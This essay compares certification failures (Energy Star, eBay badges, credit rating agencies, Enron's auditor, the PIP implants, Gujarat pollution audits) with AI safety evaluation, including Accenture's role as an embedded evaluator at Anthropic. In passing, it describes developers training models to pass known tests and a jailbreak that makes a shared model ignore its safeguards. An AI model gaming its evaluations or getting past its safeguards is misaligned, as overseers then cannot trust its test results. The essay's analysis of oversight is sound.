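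One of the 15 products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also accepted a heat pump with better figures than any product on its list, without questioning the figures. Real companies then contacted two of the fake firms to buy their products because the firms were listed as Energy Star partners.

The main trouble seems to have been that nobody checked the manufacturer's figures for most products, rather than that the officials who ran the programme had no profits to lose. Only four of the 20 applications required any independent verification. In two of those cases, Energy Star had chosen the firm that would do the checking, and the controls worked. In another, the investigators certified for themselves that the product met a safety standard.

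The test shows that a determined liar could get the label, but not that most labelled fridges wasted energy. Officials pointed out that they tested some products after sale and that manufacturers checked one another, but GAO didn't examine those controls. Rivals can police an energy label fairly well because anyone can buy a fridge and measure its electricity use. AI companies can test each other's public models in the same way, but not models kept for internal use.

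GAO also found a way to make exposure likely before anyone is harmed. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how Energy Star began to overhaul its standards and certification after GAO's report. A public body could test AI certifiers the same way, by sending them a system in which it had planted a dangerous flaw and publishing how many found it. In the bond model, this would raise q and shorten k at modest cost.

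### eBay's seller badges

eBay's badge for its best sellers did track quality. Ordinary customer ratings were of little use for telling sellers apart, since the typical seller's feedback was 100 per cent positive. An older badge, Powerseller, rewarded the volume of sales more than good service. In September 2009 eBay replaced it with a stricter one, Top Rated Seller, which took account of disputes that only eBay could see.

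Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, studied the change with eBay's own data. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent. They measured quality by positive ratings as a share of all a seller's transactions, so a dissatisfied buyer who left no rating still counted against the seller. Sellers who kept the badge were better than those who lost it. Some of those who lost it improved their service and won it back within three months, while other established sellers hardly changed. By a rough estimate, buyers were about 2 per cent better off.

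*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2013) compared listings on eBay's British site in which the same seller offered the same item with and without the badge. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7 per cent, and buyers would pay about 94 pence more for a £14 item with the badge. The chance of a sale rose by 11 per cent in categories where few listings had a badge and by 4 per cent where many did. Sellers with short records gained more from the badge than those with long ones, which suggests that a mark helps most when buyers have little other information.

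eBay's position was almost the reverse of TRUSTe's. It could see every dispute, it reassessed British sellers every month, and a seller who fell short lost the badge at once. It didn't sell the badge either. It gave Top Rated Sellers a 20 per cent discount on its commission, so every badge it awarded cost it money, and a bad seller who drove buyers away would cost it more. An AI certifier could come close to these conditions for a customer-service agent that handles thousands of requests a day, if the company shared its complaints. It couldn't do so for catastrophic risk, because there would be no stream of small disasters to count.

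Even a good badge changes what sellers aim for. eBay later based its badge more on things sellers could control, such as whether tracking data showed that they had posted parcels on time. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) summarises research by Hui, Jin and Liu, who found that sellers improved on whatever eBay measured, and that many did just enough to stay above the cutoff. Buyers gave the badge more weight in markets where those measurements matched their own experience. eBay also published detailed ratings on each seller's profile page, but fewer than 1 per cent of buyers looked at them. An AI certifier that issues a simple mark and puts its reservations in a long report should expect few customers to read them.

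## What the rating agencies' failure before 2008 shows

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch had far more to lose than TRUSTe did. These credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. AAA is the best grade, BBB is the lowest that counts as "investment grade", and traders call anything below that junk. Moody's began grading railway bonds in 1909, and by the 1990s investors around the world relied on the agencies' grades for corporate bonds. The agencies then used the same scale to grade new kinds of securities made from American mortgages.

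In 2006, Moody's gave AAA to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities worth $869 billion, or more than 30 securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them. These figures come from a 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, as reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Moody's gave AAA to 42,625 such securities between 2000 and 2007, while only four American companies held that grade at the time of the hearing. By April 2010, Moody's had cut 73 per cent of its AAA mortgage securities from 2006 to junk.

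### From mortgages to AAA securities

A mortgage-backed security entitles its owner to part of the payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it usually divides the pool into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of mortgages and the bank sells three tranches.

| Losses on the mortgages | Bottom tranche ($5m) loses | Middle tranche ($5m), rated BBB, loses | Top tranche ($90m), rated AAA, loses |
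|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $4m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $8m | $5m | $3m | Nothing |
| $10m | $5m | $5m | Nothing |
| $12m | $5m | $5m | $2m |

The top tranche is safer than the mortgages behind it because its owners lose nothing until losses on the pool pass $10 million. The agencies gave AAA ratings to between 80 and 95 per cent of a typical pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit.

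The middle tranches were harder to sell, so bankers put them into another security, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). One banker says in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, "we created the investor". CDOs eventually bought nearly all the BBB tranches. Suppose a CDO buys the middle tranches of ten pools like the one above for a total of $50 million and divides them into its own tranches. Its $35 million top tranche loses money only if the other $15 million is gone, so more than three of the ten BBB tranches would have to fail. The agencies typically rated 70 or 80 per cent of a CDO AAA, even when most of what it held was BBB.

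### How the AAA grade came undone

The agencies justified this by diversification, reasoning that if one BBB tranche failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of the ten tranches has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and loses everything if it fails. If they fail independently, the chance that four or more fail in the same year is only about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a housing slump comes one year in 20. In a slump, each tranche has an 81 per cent chance of failing, and in other years it has a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the tranches now mostly fail together, which nobody could discover by studying one tranche at a time. The chance that four or more fail in the same year rises to about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times what it was before.

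The mistake is easy to make with a short record. An analyst with ten years of data has a 60 per cent chance of having seen no slump. If she hasn't seen one, she will conclude that each tranche fails 1 per cent of the time and that failures are unrelated. On those assumptions, the CDO's top tranche would lose money in about two years out of a million, but it actually does so in one year out of 20.

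The agencies were in much the same position. Many of the riskier kinds of mortgage were new, and lenders had made most of them while house prices were rising. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told the Senate that the 2006 loans at first performed much like subprime loans in the downturn of 2000 and 2001. But house prices kept rising through that downturn, so it could not show how the loans would perform when prices fell. A borrower who loses her job in a rising market can sell the house and repay the loan, while in a falling market she may owe more than the house is worth.

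When house prices fell across the country, the mortgage securities failed together. Borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky lending was concentrated, so good loans in one region didn't offset losses in another as they were supposed to. CDOs made this much worse, because an agency that was only somewhat too optimistic about mortgages could be completely wrong about a CDO. If every pool in the example loses $10 million, the original AAA tranches lose nothing, but all ten BBB tranches lose everything and the CDO's AAA tranche is worthless.

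Some of the original pools did very badly too. The New York Times (2008) followed one that Goldman Sachs put together from $338 million of second mortgages to subprime borrowers. Moody's and S&P rated its safest tranche AAA in August 2006. Moody's cut that rating to the equivalent of BBB a year later, and to junk less than four months after that. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee. In July 2008, Merrill Lynch sold more than $30 billion of CDOs for 22 cents on the dollar.

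### Honest error and generous adjustments

The agencies say they made an honest mistake. McDaniel called the worsening of the economy "unprecedented and unanticipated", and S&P responded to the Senate report by saying it regretted not foreseeing the housing downturn, as HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports. The best evidence for their explanation is that banks, which don't usually keep securities they know are bad, made the same mistake with their own money. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the supposedly safest CDO tranches, and the insurer AIG guaranteed others. All four suffered some of the largest losses of the crisis.

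However, the agencies had reason to doubt their models. The Senate subcommittee released internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to act on their own warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011). Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, thought in 2005 that the firm was spending far too little on rating these CDOs accurately, though he did not think its ratings were wrong.

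Analysts also departed from the models, consistently toward larger AAA tranches. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model got the largest adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

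Griffin and Tang found that factors that might justify overruling a model, such as an unusually good CDO manager, did little to explain the analysts' adjustments. If the analysts had known something useful that the model left out, the CDOs they favoured should have performed better than the model predicted. Although modelling error explains why the whole market was too optimistic, it can't explain why analysts overruled their model in the issuers' favour.

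### Fees and shopping for ratings

The obvious possible cause is the issuer-pays model, in which the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. When the Commission asked Witt whether banks threatened to leave, he answered, "Oh God, are you kidding? All the time." Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three agencies' yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

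The Consumer Federation of America's *Request for Re-Proposal Relating to Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) summarises the Justice Department's allegations against S&P. The company had policies to keep its ratings independent, but executives and analysts allegedly ignored them when profit or market share was at stake. The department also alleged that they delayed models that would have measured risk better, altered models that gave unwelcome results, and sometimes overrode a rating on the spot. S&P settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

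The issuer-pays model doesn't easily explain the timing of the failure, because issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without a comparable disaster. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the complexity of the new securities set off a dormant problem called ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the best one.

Suppose two honest agencies independently estimate the value of a bond worth 100, and each is equally likely to guess high or low. For a simple bond, each estimate is either 99 or 101. An issuer that publishes the higher of the two will report 100.5 on average, which is only a slight overstatement. For a complex bond, each estimate is either 80 or 120, and the published figure averages 110. Both agencies are unbiased, but investors who see only the higher estimate will pay too much. A developer that runs five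 safety tests and publishes only the best result introduces the same bias, but in the bond example neither agency needs to know it is happening.

The evidence for shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. That fits with issuers hiding a second, worse opinion, but more than 80 per cent of tranches had two or three ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, looked at defaults and found nearly the opposite. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The two studies measured failure differently, and defaults are probably the better measure because they don't depend on how quickly an agency admitted its mistake.

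Griffin and his colleagues think that *catering* fits better. An agency that caters to an issuer changes its opinion to keep the business, so the issuer doesn't need to hide anything. The researchers found that an agency adjusted its results upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about how likely defaults were to happen together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Investors paid extra for a second rating because they believed it was an independent opinion.

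### Competition and rules that required ratings

If agencies cater to issuers, more competition should make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this on the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two larger agencies. As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, a 2015 re-examination, accounted for such differences between industries and no longer found a link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. Both studies also concern corporate bonds, and investors had much more information about these than about CDOs. It seems safest to conclude only that competition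 can weaken an agency's standards when issuers choose the agency.

Another explanation is that government regulation contributed to the failure. Many pension funds and money-market funds could buy only securities with the highest grades, and banks needed less capital to hold those securities. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that concern for reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them, and they point instead to regulators' growing reliance on ratings. If a fund manager needs an AAA security to satisfy a rule, the grade is useful to her even if she doubts it. The agency can then keep selling grades that investors no longer believe, so it loses less business when its reputation is damaged.

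Rules explain only part of investors' reliance on the ratings, because many investors relied on them without being required to. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention.

These causes probably worked together. Because the products were complex and had short records, the agencies could defend a wide range of ratings, and their income depended on choosing generous ones. The rules ensured a large market for those ratings. The conflict of interest alone doesn't explain why the agencies did better with corporate bonds, for which issuers also paid, and error alone doesn't explain why the analysts' adjustments went mostly in one direction.

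### When a reputation is worth risking

The agencies always said that they would not inflate ratings because doing so would put their reputations at risk. In this argument, a good reputation works like a bond. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested the argument with a mathematical model in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

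An example much simpler than their model shows why. An agency earns $100 million a year and could raise its income from complex products by half if it were lenient. If those products bring in $20 million, leniency would earn it an extra $10 million a year but risk the $80 million it earns elsewhere. If they bring in $80 million, leniency would earn it an extra $40 million and risk only $20 million. In the second case, the agency has much less reason to protect its reputation.

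In the model, when complex products become a major source of the agency's income, it sometimes rates too leniently, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. An excellent reputation can be a warning sign because it makes undeserved grades easier to sell. Levin's figures suggest that the agencies moved steadily in this direction between 2002 and 2007.

Mathis and colleagues recommended a "platform-pays" system, in which issuers would pay a central platform, such as a stock exchange, and the platform would choose and pay the agency. Issuers could then no longer reward a lenient agency by hiring it to rate their next security.

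### Settlements, new rules and the plan nobody adopted

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states. Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*. The two settlements together equal a little more than a third of the three agencies' 2007 revenue, and they came eight years or more after most of the ratings. S&P committed further misconduct in 2011, when the causes of the earlier failure were already widely known. It agreed to pay another $77 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and two states over those ratings, which were of commercial mortgage securities, according to a press release from the commission (SEC, 2015).

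In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told regulators to remove their references to credit ratings, which reduced the captive demand that Cole and Cooley describe. It also required rating agencies to have effective internal controls and told the SEC to stop sales considerations from influencing ratings. The SEC adopted its main rules only in August 2014, by three votes to two (Federal Financial Analytics' *SEC Clamps Down on Credit Rating Agencies* (2014)).

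The boldest proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which agency gave each new complex security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, but an agency could not have won more work by giving generous ratings. The final act replaced the plan with a study. Someone who helped write the section on rating agencies told the Center for Public Integrity that it was "the most disappointing section in the bill". At a public discussion the SEC held in May 2013, Commissioner Aguilar backed the SEC's effort to improve the system (*Addressing Conflicts of Interest In the Credit Ratings Industry*, 2013), but the SEC never adopted the plan.

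The SEC now examines the agencies every year, and at first it found elementary failures. According to the Consumer Federation of America, a 2013 examination found that one of the larger agencies had changed ratings at an issuer's suggestion without the required approval from a manager. Another finding was that an agency had waited three months to revise a rating it knew it had to change, then cut it by five grades, from investment grade to junk. A year later, SEC (2014) reported overall improvements in compliance and record keeping. Morningstar's rating business said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* (2014) that ratings shopping was still "alive and well", but that agencies had not yet lowered their standards. Morningstar was a smaller competitor and would have gained if issuers had less control.

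At the end of 2025 the same three agencies still accounted for 93 per cent of outstanding ratings in the United States, and issuers still paid for most ratings. But the agencies had lost a significant part of the market for rating mortgage securities to smaller firms. So their reputations suffered most where they had failed, while their older business carried on. This is evidence against the theory that an established firm will be careful with a new product for fear of losing its existing business.

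### Where AI certifiers resemble the agencies

The rating agencies were good at reading a company's accounts and comparing them with decades of defaults, but those skills didn't enable them to predict how thousands of risky mortgages would perform in a slump. UL and KPMG are likewise using reputations earned in older fields to certify AI safety, and their existing skills may not carry over.

AI certifiers have even less data on failures than the rating agencies' analysts, who had some history of mortgage defaults, though it came from good years. AI certifiers have almost no record of catastrophes to draw on, and much of their experience comes from models weaker than those now on sale.

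AI products may also fail together, because many run on the same few frontier models. Suppose a certifier approves 100 customer-service agents that all use one model, after testing each agent separately. If someone then finds a way to make that model ignore its safeguards, dozens of the agents may fail in the same week. A certifier that treated the 100 passes as independent evidence would have made the CDO analysts' mistake. Insurers such as AIUC face the same problem. AIG needed a government rescue after guaranteeing CDOs it believed were safe.

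Developers can also shop for assessors. Two AI evaluators may honestly disagree about a complicated model much more than two laboratories testing a toaster would. A developer could ask both how they would test the model and hire the one with the less demanding methods. If the developer knows the tests in advance, it could also train the model to do well on them. Similarly, the CDO manager Wing Chau told the Commission that his job was to create structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy.

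For now, the finding by Mathis and colleagues favours the established firms. AI certificates probably bring in only a small part of what UL and the large accounting firms earn, so their other work gives them a reason to be careful. That reason will weaken if AI becomes a main source of income. A start-up that sells only AI certificates has no other income to protect. METR doesn't have the same conflict because it doesn't charge developers for its assessments, though its access depends on their goodwill.

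### Where the comparison fails

Apart from the European rules that require a notified body for some systems, no rule yet makes an AI mark a condition of purchase the way rules once required AAA grades. A company that distrusts a certificate can buy another product or run its own tests. A bad certifier should therefore find it harder to stay in business than a bad rating agency did. This could change quickly if governments or insurers required a particular mark. Experience with Dodd-Frank suggests that they should be careful about writing private certificates into their rules, because regulators had to spend years removing ratings from theirs.

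The buyers also differ. People who bought CDOs were mostly professionals, with large sums at stake and staff who could have studied the mortgages, but they still relied on the ratings. An ordinary chatbot user has less time and knowledge, and will probably rely on a certification mark even more. Large companies that buy AI are closer to the CDO investors, but those investors' record gives little reason to expect professional buyers to catch a certifier's mistakes.

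AI certifiers have one large advantage over the rating agencies, because they can attack a model thousands of times before anyone buys it. An analyst in 2006 couldn't cause a housing slump to see what would happen to a CDO. Certifiers that only read documents don't get this advantage, and for those that run tests, its size depends on how closely the tests resemble the real danger.

The rating agencies' mistakes were easier to count than an AI certifier's mistakes about catastrophic risk would be. Missed mortgage payments are recorded, so anyone could eventually compare Moody's ratings with what happened. There may never be a comparable check on AI certificates for catastrophic risk.

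Some proposals for AI auditing already borrow from finance. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also cite AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) goes further, favouring letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund, which is close to the plan Congress dropped. This would be easier to do in AI now than it was in credit ratings in 2010, when the agencies were defending a business worth billions. But the White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to each developer.

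## Whether a certifier paid by its client can stay independent

A developer that chooses its own auditor can influence the result without asking for a false report. Economists and psychologists have studied how this happens in accounting and environmental inspection, and their findings suggest which remedies might work for AI.

### How a client can influence its assessor

The simplest way for a certifier to lose its independence is through its contract with the client. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article on accountants, says many of their difficulties arise because the companies they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them. An auditor that finds a serious problem therefore puts its income at risk, while the investors who would benefit from the finding usually have little say in whether it keeps the job.

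The risk to independence is much greater if the auditor also sells the client other services. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year on an audit, expects to keep the client for ten years, and has an even chance of being dismissed if its report is unfavourable. Ignoring interest, an honest unfavourable report costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the auditor also makes $2 million a year advising the same client, and would lose that work too, the average cost rises to $11 million.

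Jobs can also make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging the work of friends.

The client may also negotiate the scope. Desai describes a developer that disputes a finding about a security flaw and presses the evaluator to narrow the assessment. If the evaluator agrees, every sentence in its report may still be true. She also warns about a firm that reviews controls it helped design, since a bad review would criticize its own work.

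### Bias without dishonesty

Finally, a certifier can lose its independence without any pressure from the client. In "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that unconscious bias was a bigger problem in auditing than corruption. People tend to accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look for faults in evidence against it.

The article describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though they had no real client and no fee to lose.

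Real audits involve pressures that the experiment left out. The auditor knows the client's staff personally, while the investors who might lose money are strangers. Approving a doubtful figure avoids an argument today, and any harm comes later. An auditor who let a small problem pass last year must either let it pass again or admit the earlier mistake.

As Martin explains in a summary of the article, people can't control these biases even when they try, and very little ambiguity is enough to produce them. AI evaluation involves plenty of ambiguity. If a model fails a dangerous task in 38 of 40 attempts, an evaluator could conclude that it is unreliable and therefore fairly safe, or that a criminal who kept trying would succeed. Both readings are defensible, and an evaluator who wants to keep the client may sincerely prefer the first.

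Many professionals reply that their ethical standards protect them, with a few dishonest exceptions. Such standards probably do help against bribes, because an auditor notices when somebody offers one. They help less against a bias the auditor doesn't notice. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein advised American regulators to forget about "better training or stronger sanctions" and eliminate the conflicts of interest themselves. That advice goes further than the experiment can support, because the experiment shows how auditors lean in ambiguous cases but not how often this bias causes real audits to fail.

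### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned its early reputation by turning down a client. Its founder refused to approve the company's misleading accounts "for all the money in the city of Chicago" (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004). The firm later audited Enron, which hid debts and inflated its profits.

Enron had almost every means of capturing its auditor, Andersen. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed the risks of Enron's complicated deals and whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. A month later, Andersen removed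 Carl Bass from the Enron account after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 staff.

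Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so under the bond theory Andersen had every reason to refuse. But the firm's reputation belonged to thousands of partners, while the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended largely on Enron. Trusting a famous firm to protect its name therefore means trusting it to control the few people who handle each client. Bass was supposed to provide that control at Andersen, but the firm overruled him.

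Enron was an extreme case, but other audits were failing too. Moore and Loewenstein report that American companies together made about 28 corrections a year to their published accounts between 1977 and 1997, and about 160 a year over the next five years.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Unlike Andersen, TÜV Rheinland had no consulting business with the company whose products it certified, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP needed a notified body to approve its quality system before it could use the CE mark. PIP chose and paid that body itself, as EU law allowed.

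TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. They didn't test the implants or examine the business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French health inspectors found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

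The courts took another decade to settle what a certifier owed these women, and they didn't always agree:

- In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, who argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The court found that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. The court also said that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.
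- In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in another case that a notified body can be liable to patients if it neglects its duties. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.
- In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to many of the women who had sued. Another French appeal court had cleared it in 2015.

TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. Its claim to have followed the rules is fairly strong, because an honest inspector who did only what the law clearly required might well have missed the fraud too. But PIP could have chosen from dozens of notified bodies, and one known for unannounced visits and reading invoices would probably have lost business to the rest. When clients choose their assessors, the legal minimum tends to become the normal standard. The EU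 has since raised that minimum, and notified bodies must now inspect manufacturers of such devices without warning at least once every five years.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the conflict of interest itself distorts audits, and that regulators can address it, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator.

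Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and each team to 15 factories a year, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

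The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random selection, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
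3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen, but not when or where.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors, so that they could compare the two.

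| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| How the factories' pollution changed | Comparison group | Fell by 0.21 standard deviations |

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. On average, the reported figures were 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The new system reduced that gap by 50 to 70 per cent.

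Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, where the factory hadn't chosen it. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution had fallen, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. If the regulator had not acted on the reports, better auditing might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

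The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work together. Higher pay alone wouldn't help if a factory could still pay for a favourable report on the side. Repeat readings alone would do little if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to win its next client. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the samples. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

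The researchers also caution that their results on pollution may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easy to measure a second time, but AI evaluators would need a test that another team could repeat on the same version of the model. Such a test is possible for some questions, such as how often a chatbot's safeguards stop a known kind of attack, but repeating a judgement about how a future model might behave is hard.

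### Accenture at Anthropic

AI companies are building a system closer to Gujarat's old one. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, checking whether they pursue goals their developer didn't intend, and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in late trading.

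Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own sales strategy and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. They also launched a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's own use of that tool was to be Anthropic's largest deployment. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading companies to use the models that its evaluators will examine, and a finding that Claude was dangerous would hurt its own sales.

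Anthropic has acknowledged that evaluators have no settled system of funding and no standards for what they should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will pay for the evaluator's work directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

One can defend the arrangement because creating a fund or passing a law could take years, and the models are being released now. Accenture also knows how large companies use AI, which a small research group may not. Anthropic has other evaluators too, including METR, which takes no payment from it. If Accenture missed something serious, one of them might notice.

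A client can compromise a certifier's independence even when it provides little of the certifier's revenue, as Enron did with less than 1 per cent of Andersen's. Anthropic's share of Accenture's revenue would also be small. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The concern is whether managers whose careers depend on the Anthropic business have any influence over the evaluators at Faculty.

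Critics had set out a stricter rule on the day of the announcement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they assess and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition by a wide margin. Some signatories run evaluation organisations, and the condition would exclude several of their largest competitors, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on who benefits.

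American rules for auditors of company accounts are about as strict. They forbid an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a client, except as an ordinary customer. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed clients for six months because it had audited PeopleSoft, a software company, while selling services jointly with it. Under these rules, an accounting firm that had a joint business group with Anthropic, as Accenture does, could hardly audit Anthropic's accounts.

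### Friendship, donors and a missing definition

Removing the commercial ties wouldn't remove every threat to an embedded evaluator's independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both spoke to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

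Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are useless with nobody to explain them. But the conversations that help an evaluator understand a company are also likely to make the evaluator like its staff. Bank supervisors face this problem too. One partial remedy is for colleagues who have never met the developer's staff to review the evaluator's conclusions.

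Nonprofit evaluators have ties to AI companies through their donors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He finds that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the money for BP's and Shell's inspectors came through a charity.

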